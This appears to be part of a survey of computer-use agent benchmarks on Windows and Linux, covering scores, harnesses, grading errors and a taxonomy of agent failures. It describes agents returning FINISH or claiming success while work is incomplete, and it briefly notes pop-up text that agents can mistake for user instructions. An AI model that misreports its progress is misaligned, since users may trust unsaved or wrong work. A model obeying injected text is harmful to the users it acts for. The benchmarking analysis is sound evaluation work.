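On long tasks, agents score much higher when partial credit counts. *CUAWright* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.9% on OSWorld 2.0 with partial credit but fully completed only 29 of 105 tasks (27.6%). The leaderboard site Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% without. For Sai, an agent from the company Simular, the figures are 73.0% and 28.3%. Sai trails Claude by about five points with partial credit and 13 without, though the Claude run used modified tasks and grading.

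The same effect appears in everyday use. *Are We There Yet* (2026) describes a three-week study in which blind participants gave 1,258 commands across 12 desktop applications. GPT-5 completed 52.5% of them. It partly completed another 431, about a third, finishing an average of 68.3% of the required steps. Counting those steps would raise its score to about 76%. But someone who can't see the screen may find a half-completed form harder to deal with than an empty one, so 52.5% seems the less misleading figure.

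A score's label doesn't always show whether a developer counted only completed tasks or also gave credit for partial progress. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) points out that a published table gives Qwen-UI-Agent a "success rate" of 79.5 on OSWorld-Verified, while the accompanying text describes partial progress.

WAA has less of this problem because nearly all its checks are pass or fail. When Wang and colleagues compared harnesses on 111 WAA tasks, only two tasks earned partial credit with each harness. But FAIL is the correct answer for 13 of WAA's 154 tasks, so an agent that gave up immediately on every task would score 8.4%. Navi scored 8.6% with GPT-4o, UIA and OmniParser.

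### Why UFO's score fell from 86% to 19.5%

UFO's first test, WindowsBench, consists of 50 requests that Zhang and colleagues put together themselves. UFO ran on GPT-4V and completed 43 of them. On WAA it ran on GPT-4o, with a 30-step limit, and completed 30 of 154 tasks.

Part of the drop comes from LibreOffice. WindowsBench includes Microsoft programs such as Word and PowerPoint, but WAA's 43 office tasks use LibreOffice, and UFO completed none of them. It completed only 27% of the other 111 tasks.

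The WindowsBench score also counts only the best of three runs for each request. A test by Yang and colleagues, the developers of GUI-HARVEST, suggests how much this raises the score. They ran six combinations of model and harness three times each on 361 OSWorld tasks. Depending on the combination, 11.8% to 20.4% of the tasks "flipped", scoring zero in at least one run and above zero in another. A task completed in one or two of the three runs counts as a third or two thirds of a success in the average score, but as a full success in the best-of-three score. At these flip rates, keeping the best run would add roughly 4 to 14 percentage points. UFO's two scores are more than 66 points apart, so harder tasks probably explain most of the gap.

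### WAA scores from 2024 to 2026

This table follows the scores on the full set of 154 tasks. A dash means that there is no step limit to compare.

| System | Model | Published | Step limit | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navi | GPT-4V | 2024 | – | 19.5% |
| UFO | GPT-4o | 2025 | 30 | 19.5% |
| Operator | OpenAI's computer-use model | 2025 | 30 | 20.8% |
| UFO² | GPT-4o | 2025 | 30 | 27.9% |
| UFO² | o1 | 2025 | 30 | 30.5% |
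| Agent S3 | GPT-5 | 2026 | 50 | 50.9% |
| VLAA-GUI | Gemini 3 Flash | 2026 | 50 | 60.4% |
| VLAA-GUI | Gemini 3 Flash | 2026 | 100 | 61.0% |
| OS-Symphony | GPT-5 | 2026 | 50 | 63.5% |
| GUI-HARVEST | GPT-5 | 2026 | 50 | 64.8% |
| UI-Mate | UI-Mate-27B | August 2026 | – | 66.2% |
| Comparison in *UI-Mate* | Claude Sonnet 5 | August 2026 | – | 68.8% |
| Comparison in *UI-Mate* | Claude Opus 4.8 | August 2026 | – | 69.3% |
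| Comparison in *UI-Mate* | GPT-5.5 | August 2026 | – | 70.4% |
| One person | | 2024 | – | 74.5% |

In two years, the best score rose from about a quarter of the human score to within a few points of it. Better models and better harnesses both contributed. Qwen3-VL-32B completed 31.7% of the tasks in its developer's harness, 38.2% in Agent S3 and about 45% in OS-Symphony. Replacing it with GPT-5 in OS-Symphony raised the score to 63.5%. UFO² scored 30.5% with o1 and might do much better with a newer model.

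Small models remain far behind. *CANDID* (2026) tests a way to correct them while they work, with the aim of running agents on a local computer. In a single run on WAA, the method raised Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B from 21.5% to 24.7%. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 10.4% to 11.7%, a gain of two tasks. A user who runs a small model to keep all screenshots on a laptop may therefore still get roughly the performance of Navi or UFO.

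Changing the step limit can affect a score as much as changing the model. VLAA-GUI with Gemini 3 Flash scored 43.2% on OSWorld-Verified with 15 steps, 63.1% with 50 and 68.8% with 100. On WAA, raising the limit from 50 to 100 steps gained it only about one task. UFO² may have failed some tasks because of its 30-step limit, but probably not many, since its successful runs averaged only about ten steps with GPT-4o and six with o1. The amount of work in a step also varies, because some harnesses carry out several actions or a whole script in one step.

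Some WAA results cover only part of the test. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 completed 80.9% of the 111-task subset with their interface and 71.9% with Cua's driver. The first score is higher than the human score, but on the full test it could have been anywhere from 58%, if GPT-5.4 had failed all 43 missing tasks, to 86%, if it had completed them all.

### One casual user as the human baseline

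The 74.5% success rate comes from one person, whom Bonatti and colleagues describe as a casual Windows user. The participant worked through the tasks in five sittings without help from other people or the internet, and had to decide first whether each task was possible. The usual scripts checked the results.

The human score on WAA is a reasonable point of reference, but it doesn't show how well people do in general. The participant completed only 42.8% of the VLC media player tasks. Somebody who uses VLC every day would surely have done better, and somebody who had never used a spreadsheet would have struggled with LibreOffice Calc. An agent that scores 75% has matched one casual user working in partly unfamiliar programs.

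### Office tasks remain the weak point

Scores have risen much more for some types of application than for others. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the number of tasks in brackets.

| Application type | Navi, GPT-4V | UFO², o1, 30 steps | VLAA-GUI, Gemini 3 Flash, 100 steps | GUI-HARVEST, GPT-5, 50 steps | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (43) | 0.0 | 4.7 | 35.0 | 44.2 | 75.8 |
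| Web browser (30) | 27.3 | 40.0 | 73.3 | 69.7 | 76.7 |
| Windows system (24) | 33.3 | 45.8 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 83.3 |
| Coding (24) | 27.3 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 62.5 | 68.4 |
| Media and video (21) | 30.3 | 38.1 | 52.4 | 65.8 | 42.8 |
| Windows utilities (12) | 8.3 | 16.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 91.7 |

GUI-HARVEST with GPT-5 did better than the human participant on system settings and VLC, and was within nine points on browsers, coding and small utilities such as Clock and Paint. It was more than 30 points behind on office tasks, which make up 28% of WAA but 44% of the agent's failures. If it had matched the participant on office tasks and its other scores had stayed the same, its total would have been about 74%, almost the same as the human score.

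Task length may be part of the reason. The participant needed an average of 15.3 steps for a LibreOffice Calc task, compared with 8.1 across WAA. One Calc task requires a new sheet with a merged and coloured header and three pivot tables, stacked with a blank line between them. But the participant also averaged 11.7 steps on tasks in the Windows utilities, where agents now do well, so length can't be the whole explanation.

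### OSWorld-Verified, mostly on Linux

Developers of new models report scores on OSWorld-Verified more often than on WAA. OSWorld-Verified runs mainly on Linux, and most teams use 361 of its 369 tasks, leaving out eight that need a Google Drive account.

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August, from one run with 100 steps. The model had no accessibility tree or separate tool for writing code in that run. The leaderboard's top entry, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, scored 90.2%. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) reports that by November an agent from the openJiuwen project had reached 93.5% with Claude Opus 5, also with 100 steps. Anthropic's own agent had scored 83.4% with the same model.

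The openJiuwen agent completed every task in LibreOffice Writer. Many of WAA's office tasks are Windows versions of OSWorld tasks, so the low office scores on WAA don't mean that current agents can't use LibreOffice. Opus 5 is a stronger model than GPT-5, and the agent gained most on tasks where success depends on the exact state of a file or application. The openJiuwen agent might do far better than GUI-HARVEST on WAA if its methods also work on Windows.

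A high score on Linux is still a poor guide to performance on Windows. On OS-Omni, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85.4% of the Linux tasks and 62.5% of the Windows tasks. The tasks differ between the two systems, which might explain some of the gap. But the Windows tasks weren't unusually hard for people, who did slightly better on them than on OS-Omni as a whole. People needed an average of 67.5 steps for OS-Omni's tasks, compared with 15 for OSWorld's.

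### How much a difference of a few points means

One task is worth 0.65 percentage points on WAA and about two points on OSWorld-W. With so few tasks, a score depends a good deal on which ones the test happens to include. If *p* is the success rate and *N* the number of tasks, the standard error is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / N)

UFO² with o1 completed 47 of 154 tasks (31%) on WAA and 16 of 49 (33%) on OSWorld-W. The 95% confidence intervals are about 24% to 38% and 21% to 47%, respectively. They estimate how much the scores could vary on other sets of similar tasks.

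Scores also vary when an agent repeats the same tasks, because some tasks flip between success and failure. A clock, a notification or a slow-loading page changes the screenshot, which can change the next click and everything after it. In one example from Yang and colleagues, two runs took the same first four steps but diverged at the fifth, and one succeeded while the other failed. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the standard error from this variation was 1.61 points for one run of 361 tasks and 0.93 for the average of three runs. If tasks flip as often on WAA, a single run there has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

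Several gaps in the WAA table are smaller than that. GUI-HARVEST leads OS-Symphony by 1.3 points and GPT-5.5 leads Claude Sonnet 5 by 1.6, which is about two tasks in each case, so neither lead shows which system is better.

Yang and colleagues say that all their own scores are averages of three runs, but their WAA scores look more like results from single runs. Both of their models' scores on office, system, coding and utility tasks correspond to whole numbers of tasks, such as 19 of 43. Averages of three runs would usually include thirds of a task.

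Wang and colleagues tested their interface and Cua's driver on the same tasks, which makes the comparison more precise. Of the 110 tasks that ran to the end with both harnesses, their interface did better on 14, Cua's driver did better on 6, and the other 90 came out the same. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 12% of the time. Their interface is probably better, but one run of each harness isn't enough to be sure.

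Scores for the same model also vary with harness settings and task versions. GPT-5.6 Sol's partial score on OSWorld 2.0 is 62.7% in Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*, 65.7% according to OpenAI, and 67.9% in *CUAWright*.

### When the checking script is wrong

Some recorded failures are not the agent's fault. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that had been scored as failures on OSWorld-Verified or one of four web benchmarks. Two AI models judged every run from its screenshots and actions. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those the models disagreed on.

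They concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task acceptably but the script rejected the result. In another 4.7%, the task was broken. One OSWorld task involved the battery percentage, but the virtual machine had no battery data. On OSWorld alone, 10 of the 57 verdicts were wrong (17.5%).

These figures are approximate because the reviewers often disagreed. On the 104 runs they all judged, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% depending on the reviewer. Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they can't say how often a script passes bad work.

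The audit did not cover WAA, but about two thirds of WAA's tasks come from OSWorld, so it may well have similar faults. If 17.5% of the failures recorded for GUI-HARVEST with GPT-5 were really successes, its score would be about 71% instead of 64.8%. The human score might rise too, since the same scripts judged the participant's work.

### A baseline with the wrong model name

When Zhang and colleagues introduced UFO², they compared it with five other agents. They wrote that four of these, including Navi and OmniAgent, used GPT-4o, and that every agent had a limit of 30 steps. OmniAgent combines OmniParser with a GPT model that plans the actions. Its WAA scores, however, are identical to older ones from Bonatti and colleagues, who used GPT-4V.

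| Source and model | Office | Web | System | Coding | Media | Utilities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: OmniAgent, "GPT-4o" | 0.0 | 27.3 | 33.3 | 27.3 | 30.3 | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Bonatti and colleagues: Navi with UIA and OmniParser, GPT-4V | 0.0 | 27.3 | 33.3 | 27.3 | 30.3 | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Bonatti and colleagues: the same set-up, GPT-4o | 0.0 | 13.7 | 29.2 | 0.0 | 10.3 | 0.0 | 8.6 |

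All seven of Zhang and colleagues' figures for Navi also match a row from Bonatti and colleagues. That row is for GPT-4o with UIA and Microsoft's proprietary detectors, so Zhang and colleagues name the right model.

Agents vary so much between runs that new tests would almost certainly not have reproduced all 14 numbers. Zhang and colleagues seem to have taken both sets of WAA scores from the older paper and labeled one set with the wrong model name. In that case, the 30-step limit may not apply to either set.

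The mistake understates UFO²'s lead over OmniAgent, because the same set-up scored only 8.6% with GPT-4o. It doesn't affect the comparison with Operator, the strongest of the five on WAA, because Operator's scores don't come from the older paper.

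## Where agents fail in complex interfaces

A success rate doesn't show why an agent failed, so somebody has to read the log of a failed run and work out which step went wrong.

### Six kinds of failure

Detection, grounding, execution and planning can each fail within a single step. Over several steps, an agent can also lose information it needs later, or report a task as complete when it isn't. The Windows examples in this table are invented but typical.

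| Failure | Example | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Control not detected | A button in LibreOffice is on the screen, but the harness never lists it | The screenshot contains the control and the list doesn't |
| Wrong control chosen | The model means "Reply" in Outlook but gives the number of "Reply All" | The control it names and the control it picks differ |
| Action without effect | The agent clicks in a window that runs with administrator rights, and Windows blocks the click | The target is right, but the screen before and after is the same |
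| Wrong plan | The user wants an Excel column hidden, and the agent deletes it | Each action does what the model intended, but the intention doesn't fit the request |
| Lost information | The agent reads a total in a PDF and types a different one into Excel 20 steps later | The correct value appears early in the log and then changes or disappears |
| False report of completion | The agent returns FINISH while Windows is still asking whether to replace a file | The last screenshot or the saved file contradicts the final message |

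A reviewer can tell these apart only with the list of controls, the model's written reasoning, and screenshots from before and after each action. Zhang and colleagues designed UFO² to record each session's prompts, model outputs, control data and screenshots, and to compile them into a readable log. An agent that works from screenshots alone has no list of controls, so if it overlooks a visible button, the only sign may be that the button never appears in the model's output.

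One mistake often causes others, so reviewers usually label the earliest one that made the run fail. *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a LibreOffice Calc run that should have produced a line chart but produced a chart with points but no lines. At step 21, the model treated "Points and Lines" as already selected, although the screenshot showed "Points Only" highlighted. Of the mistakes in the table, this is closest to choosing the wrong control. A reviewer who looked only at the finished chart might have labeled it a false report of completion.

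### A case that two reviewers could label differently

*WindowsWorld* (Li, Li et al., 2026) shows an agent that was supposed to copy data from Excel into Word. It copied the data, but its attempt to switch to Word failed, and it pasted the data back into the Excel sheet.

One reviewer could label this an action without effect, because the window switch did nothing and the paste would otherwise have been correct. Another could label it a wrong plan, because the agent pasted without checking which window was in front. The first label seems better if the agent sent the switch and the paste together, since it had no chance to check in between. If the agent received a screenshot of Excel and pasted anyway, the missing check seems more important.

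Repeated actions are hard to label for the same reason. Dong and colleagues count repetition as a planning failure if the agent can't find another approach, and as a verification failure if it has a workable plan but doesn't notice that an action had no effect. The clicks may look identical in both cases. *JarvisGUI* (2026), which tests agents on tasks spanning several devices, classifies only what the agents visibly did. An agent that moves to the next device before a file has finished uploading, for example, may have forgotten the file's destination, clicked the wrong item or misread the progress message.

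With detailed rules, reviewers can still agree fairly well. For CUADebug, two reviewers separately labelled each of 204 failed runs. They chose the same broad category for 94.6% and the same step for 85.8%. But they could see an AI program's diagnosis while they worked, which may have led them towards the same answers.

### Why UFO²'s two tests disagreed

Zhang and colleagues reviewed every failed run of their agent UFO² in its basic version, which used GPT-4o and relied on UIA to find controls, and sorted the failures into planning errors, execution errors and undetected controls. On WAA, undetected controls accounted for more than 62% of the failures. They attribute this especially to third-party programs such as LibreOffice. On OSWorld-W, planning errors were more common. Recovery rates elsewhere in the paper are consistent with 17 planning failures and probably eight undetected-control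 failures on OSWorld-W, compared with 29 and 71 on WAA.

The disagreement comes mainly from the software being tested. WAA's 43 office tasks use LibreOffice, which doesn't fully support UIA, and the basic agent completed one of them. OSWorld-W mostly uses Microsoft Office, where UIA reports the controls well, so an agent can find the buttons and get far enough to make planning mistakes.

The tasks also differ. OSWorld-W has 22 tasks that span several applications, which need more planning than changing one setting in one program. The agent failed 20 of them, about half of its 41 failures on the benchmark.

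Some of the undetected controls on WAA must have been in programs other than LibreOffice. The agent failed 118 WAA tasks, 42 of them in LibreOffice. Even if undetected controls caused all 42 of those failures, they must also have caused about 30 of the failures in other programs.

Missing controls also can't fully explain the poor results in LibreOffice. Operator, an agent from early 2025, works from screenshots and doesn't need UIA, but it completed only about three of the 43 tasks. GUI-HARVEST, which also finds controls in screenshots, later completed 19 of them with GPT-5. Better models and harnesses evidently helped a great deal, although LibreOffice's support for UIA may not have improved.

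### Crowded toolbars

The best measurements of how individual interface features affect agents come from web pages. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,910 short tasks, each testing one component, such as a slider, a date picker or a table. A person needed an average of 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds per task.

Clutter hurt agents that worked from screenshots much more than agents that also had the accessibility tree. With moderate clutter around the target, the average success rate fell by 14.3 percentage points for agents that clicked by coordinates and by 0.2 points for agents that chose elements from the tree. Tighter spacing lowered the two rates by 13.6 and 4.5 points, respectively.

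Which method works better can depend on how cluttered the page is. GPT-5.4 did better with coordinates on uncluttered pages (86.1%, against 81.6% with the tree) but worse on moderately cluttered ones (72.6%, against 82.3%). A Windows ribbon has dozens of small buttons close together, so the tree would probably work better there too, provided that the program describes its buttons properly.

When a user narrows a Microsoft Office window, Office collapses groups of ribbon buttons into drop-down menus. An agent that remembers where a button was in the wide window may no longer find it there.

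### Commands hidden in menus and dialogs

Many commands don't appear on the screen until the agent opens a menu, a sidebar or a dialog. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, call the failure to find such commands "hidden operation blindness". They tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, on 316 OSWorld tasks on Linux and 50 web tasks, and had an AI judge label the mistakes. The judge found hidden operation blindness in 67.1% of cases on OSWorld but only 8.0% on the web, where pages usually show their controls directly.

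In one OSWorld task, the agent had to add the "Dissolve" transition to a slide in LibreOffice Impress. The setting was behind an icon in the right sidebar, but the agent opened the Slide menu and clicked where it guessed a transition command would be. In another run, it had to create a bookmarks folder but pressed Ctrl+Shift+B, which only shows or hides the bookmarks bar.

Choi and colleagues tried several ways of using pictures from similar past runs, which might help by showing where a command is. All figures in the table are percentages, and one run can contain several kinds of mistake.

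| Pictures from past runs | Tasks completed | Wrong goal or plan | Misread screen | Missed hidden command | Missed click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 82.6 | 73.1 | 67.1 | 27.5 |
| Full screenshots | 20.4 | 75.0 | 69.6 | 78.8 | 36.1 |
| Cropped to the relevant area | 25.8 | 72.4 | 68.3 | 60.3 | 32.1 |
| Cropped, matched to the subtask, with examples of recovery | 27.2 | 67.1 | 32.3 | 52.5 | 22.5 |

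Full screenshots made the agent better at understanding its situation but worse at finding hidden commands and clicking accurately. Choi and colleagues think that irrelevant parts of the old screenshots distracted the agent. In the Impress task, a full screenshot showed the right route, but the sidebar icon was tiny and the agent clicked in the wrong place. When given a crop around the icon, it clicked correctly.

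The recovery examples helped the agent in a VLC task. It had opened the correct dialog for playing a video stream, but missed the Play button and assumed it had finished. With the examples, it reopened the dialog using Ctrl+N and completed the task. Even so, the best version completed little more than a quarter of the OSWorld tasks, so better memory fell far short of making up for a weak model.

Agents can still fail after opening the right panel. Guan and colleagues classified 8,864 failed runs from five models. In 19.9%, the agent lost a temporary state, such as an open menu or a text selection, before using it. In another 11.6%, the agent made the right choice but never confirmed it. On Windows, an agent would make the same mistake if it chose a font and then closed the dialog without pressing OK.

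These percentages are approximate because the program that assigned the labels started from an assumption based on the component being tested. When a language model labelled one agent's failures, it attributed 31.6% to choosing the wrong target, compared with 11.2% in the main analysis, and 20.0% to a missing confirmation.

### Spreadsheets, sliders and dragging

In a spreadsheet, an agent must know which cell it is in and whether it is editing that cell. In editable tables on web pages, Guan and colleagues' agents often found the correct row but failed to start editing or to save the new value. In Excel, a click similarly selects a cell without editing it, and a double-click starts editing its contents. Many ribbon commands are unavailable until the user finishes editing, so an agent that types a value and goes straight to the ribbon may find the button it wants greyed out.

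A spreadsheet also contains many cells that look alike. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, the agent entered a formula under "Total Hours" instead of "Total Earned". A formula in the wrong column can produce a plausible number and no error message.

Agents often fail to operate sliders and draggable items that people find easy to use. Guan and colleagues identified nine types of component that people could operate in one or two steps but agents operated successfully less than 60% of the time. Agents succeeded 39.9% of the time with sliders that select a range, 38.3% with the dividers between panes and 24.4% with resizing table columns.

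Agents usually found the right slider but had trouble working out how far to drag it, and they kept overshooting the required value in both directions until they ran out of steps. A person can stop dragging when the value on screen is right, but an agent usually gets its next screenshot only after finishing the drag, so it has to correct any error with another drag.

Many sliders accept arrow keys, so the model doesn't always have to drag them. UIA also has a control pattern called RangeValue that lets a program set a slider's value directly if the provider supports it. Bonatti and colleagues' font-size slider might have been easy to adjust this way if it had appeared in Navi's list. Dragging may be the only way to move a custom-drawn divider that UIA doesn't report.

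A set of tools that helps agents with most components can make them worse at dragging. An agent using Browser Use, a framework that acts on a page's structure, averaged 29.7% on drag-and-drop tasks, compared with 57.4% for agents clicking by coordinates. On text editors, the Browser Use agent averaged 83.6% and the coordinate-clicking agents 46.4%. A harness for Windows therefore needs more than one way to operate controls.

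Guan and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 912 harder tasks using only screenshots and coordinates, and it completed 65.4% of them. Its successful runs took an average of 67.4 seconds, compared with 7.1 for a person, so even a capable agent can be slow at small adjustments.

### Screens that change while the model thinks

A button can move or disappear while the model is still choosing its action. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) distinguishes this from a change in the task itself, which happens in some of its tasks when a new email or chat message arrives while the agent is working and changes what it should do. Taking a fresh screenshot before each click would help with a moving button, but an agent that never checks its inbox again would still miss the new email.

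Older benchmarks provide little evidence about timing failures. CUADebug has a category for them, but none of its 204 cases belongs there, probably because the tasks come from the original OSWorld and mostly involve files and settings that stay the same until the agent changes them. A live dashboard or a busy inbox would be a harder test of timing.

Pop-ups and web pages can also contain misleading text that an agent mistakes for an instruction from the user. CUADebug has no examples of this either, so its results don't show how well agents resist such text.

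### WindowsWorld

WindowsWorld, published in April 2026, tests many of these difficulties on Windows. It has 181 tasks in 17 applications, including Word, Excel, Acrobat, Chrome, Thunderbird and PowerShell. About 78% of the tasks involve more than one application. A language model wrote the tasks based on 16 occupations, such as accountant and software engineer, and four reviewers removed those that were ambiguous or impossible to check.

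The tasks fall into four levels:

- Level 1 has 39 tasks in a single application, such as formatting a file in VS Code.
- Level 2 has 80 tasks that pass through several applications in a fixed order. In one, the agent crops a logo to a square and emails it.
- Level 3 has 50 tasks that also require decisions or reasoning along the way.
- Level 4 has 12 impossible tasks, such as downloading a file from a project that doesn't exist. The correct response is to report failure.

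Each feasible task has intermediate checkpoints, about five on average. The logo task has four: the image is open, it is square, the agent has saved it under the new name, and it is attached to an email with the right subject. The progress score is the share of checkpoints a run reaches, with each weighted equally.

The runs are judged by a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, rather than by a checking script. Li and colleagues compared its judgments with those of two people on 100 tasks. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.87 for checkpoints and 0.83 for final results. Most disagreements arose when one window hid the result in another, or when the agent reached the right state only briefly.

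The models date from late 2025. Each ran with three kinds of input: screenshots alone, screenshots with the accessibility tree, and screenshots with numbered marks. The table gives the share of all tasks completed.

| Model | Screenshot | Screenshot and tree | Numbered marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.1% | 20.4% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8.3% | 14.8% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 0.6% | 5.0% | 2.2% |
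| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The tree helped both Gemini models and Qwen. Numbered marks were less reliable and lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score, perhaps because they added clutter. This result counts against UFO's original method, which used numbered marks, although a different harness might have produced better ones.

The best result, 20.4%, includes easy and impossible tasks. On the 130 possible tasks that involved several applications, the same setup completed 21, or 16.2%. It completed 35.9% at level 1, 17.5% at level 2 and 14.0% at level 3. Its average progress score on the possible tasks was 50.3%, so it often did a good part of the work without finishing.

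The Agent S3 harness raised Qwen3-VL-Plus's score from 0.6% to 7.2%, but Gemini 3 Flash scored 17.1% with or without it. A harness that makes up for one model's weaknesses may not help a model that doesn't have them. Gemini 3 Flash scored only 4.6% with UiPath's Screen Agent, a commercial harness.

The scores for GPT-5.2 and Claude probably reflect the set-up more than the models' abilities. In the CUADebug experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 203 of 361 OSWorld tasks, but it completed none of the 181 WindowsWorld tasks when working from screenshots. WindowsWorld's tasks are harder, but Gemini 3 Flash completed 15 of the 39 single-application tasks. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to poor reading of screenshots. A mismatch between the model's coordinates and those the harness expects seems at least as likely.

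The step limits were also tight. Agents had 25 steps for a level 2 task, which takes an expert an average of at least 18.1 actions, and 40 steps for a level 3 task, which takes an expert an average of at least 27.8. A few wrong clicks could use up the spare steps.

### Where the WindowsWorld runs stalled

Li and colleagues report that agents usually failed at an early checkpoint in tasks with several applications. Working from screenshots, Gemini 3 Flash first failed at one of the first three checkpoints in 70.8% of these runs, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 81.6%.

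Gemini 3 Flash's risk of failure rose as the task went on. It failed the first checkpoint in 23% of runs. Of the runs that passed it, about 34% failed the second, and of those that passed both, about 42% failed the third. Early failures don't show that the early steps were the hardest, because every run has to pass the first checkpoint, while few get as far as the fourth.

Tasks with several applications tend to be longer, which could explain why agents do worse on them. Li and colleagues therefore compared level 1 and level 2 tasks that needed about 11 actions each. Success fell from 46.2% with one application to 14.3% with several. This suggests that moving between applications is difficult in itself, but the percentages are consistent with groups as small as 13 and seven tasks, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

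Some failures came from how the harness entered text. It used a PyAutoGUI function that presses one key at a time, and on machines set up for Chinese, the Windows input method turned some of these keystrokes into Chinese characters. This corrupted program code and prevented the agent from opening files. A better model can't fully fix this, but a harness could avoid the problem by pasting the text or setting the field's value through UIA.

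GPT-5.2 with numbered marks correctly reported failure on three of the 12 impossible tasks, and no other general model did better. UiPath's agent did so on six, but Li and colleagues note that it often judged tasks incomplete. An agent that gives up too readily will score well on impossible tasks and badly on the rest. False reports of success are more dangerous than false reports of failure, because a user may not check a document that the agent says it has saved.

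### CUADebug's diagnosis of OSWorld failures

CUADebug breaks down failures in more detail, but all of its runs are from OSWorld on Linux. Of its 204 failed runs, 144 are from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30 from Qwen 3.5.

| Cause | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and control | 110 | Missing steps, repeated work, wrong settings, stopping too early |
| Perception | 36 | Overlooking or misreading something on the screen |
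| Grounding and interaction | 25 | Clicking the wrong place or using the wrong kind of click |
| Impossible task | 20 | Attempting the task instead of reporting that it can't be done |
| System or benchmark | 13 | Mostly faulty checks or unclear instructions |

Reasoning and control account for 54% of the failures in CUADebug, while UFO²'s review attributed most failures on WAA to undetected controls. The two results are compatible because CUADebug's agents used newer models and worked from screenshots, so an incomplete list of controls couldn't stop them. The categories also differ, since CUADebug classifies overlooking a button in a screenshot as a perception failure.

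The most common specific problem, which caused 23 runs to fail, was breaking the task down badly, such as missing a step or putting steps in the wrong order. Another 21 runs failed because the agent clicked the wrong place, and 18 because it misjudged its progress. Only two failed mainly because the agent lost earlier information, but OSWorld's tasks are short and give agents less to remember.

AI programs have difficulty finding the original mistake in a failed run. The best automatic debugger identified both the exact cause and the exact step in only 19.4% of Claude's failed runs. Even with a correct diagnosis, Claude often still failed. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues restarted Claude just before its mistake and gave it the human diagnosis, it completed 46 of the 144 tasks, compared with 20 without the diagnosis. Many of the other runs repeated the mistake or went wrong somewhere else.

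### Mistakes that surface much later

In a long task, an early mistake can go unnoticed for dozens of steps. If an agent copies last year's price list, its invoice can be wrong even if every later click works. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* notes that an error the agent doesn't catch becomes the starting point for its later steps.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) studied agent failures in workflows of more than 60 steps across several applications. Making wrong decisions and losing track of the task's state caused most of the failures, while missed clicks and typing errors mattered less. The researchers returned six agents to the middle of their own failed runs without telling them that anything was wrong. Depending on the agent, they noticed only 19.8% to 37.7% of the errors, on average 9 to 42 steps late.

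A missed click is often easier to catch than a wrong choice of price list, because the expected window doesn't open after a missed click. An agent that chooses the wrong list gets no such signal, so it has to compare its work with the original request to find the mistake, and it may have to reopen the source file.

The OSWorld 2.0 results show the same weakness in newer models. The benchmark's tasks, which also run outside Windows, take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but fully completed only 20.6% of these longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that basic mouse control and coding were no longer the main problem. Agents ignored stated requirements, missed information that arrived during the task, and guessed when they could have asked the user. They used less than 7% of their budget to find and fix their own mistakes.

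A harness can prevent some of these failures. In the openJiuwen agent, every desktop action must return a record of what it actually did. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* describes a harness that tracks the active application, foreground window and input focus, and adds a new screenshot after each action that changes something. This should prevent mistakes like pasting data meant for Word back into Excel, but the harness can't detect that the agent copied the wrong data.

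### What newer models have improved

Agents have improved most at finding small controls. The best current models can locate most of the tiny targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, while GPT-4o without help could locate almost none. Current models can also often detect buttons that UIA leaves out, so UFO²'s figure of 62% is no longer a good guide to why agents fail.

WindowsWorld's scores are probably out of date too. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 completed most of OS-Omni's Windows tasks from screenshots alone. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure progress, but these models can clearly carry out many multi-step tasks on Windows. Wrong clicks and lost information were still common among the agents tested on OS-Omni.

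Agents have also improved at long tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 fully completed about twice the share of OSWorld 2.0 tasks that Opus 4.8 did in June, though with modified tasks and grading. It did most of the required work but still left something missing or wrong in more than half the tasks.
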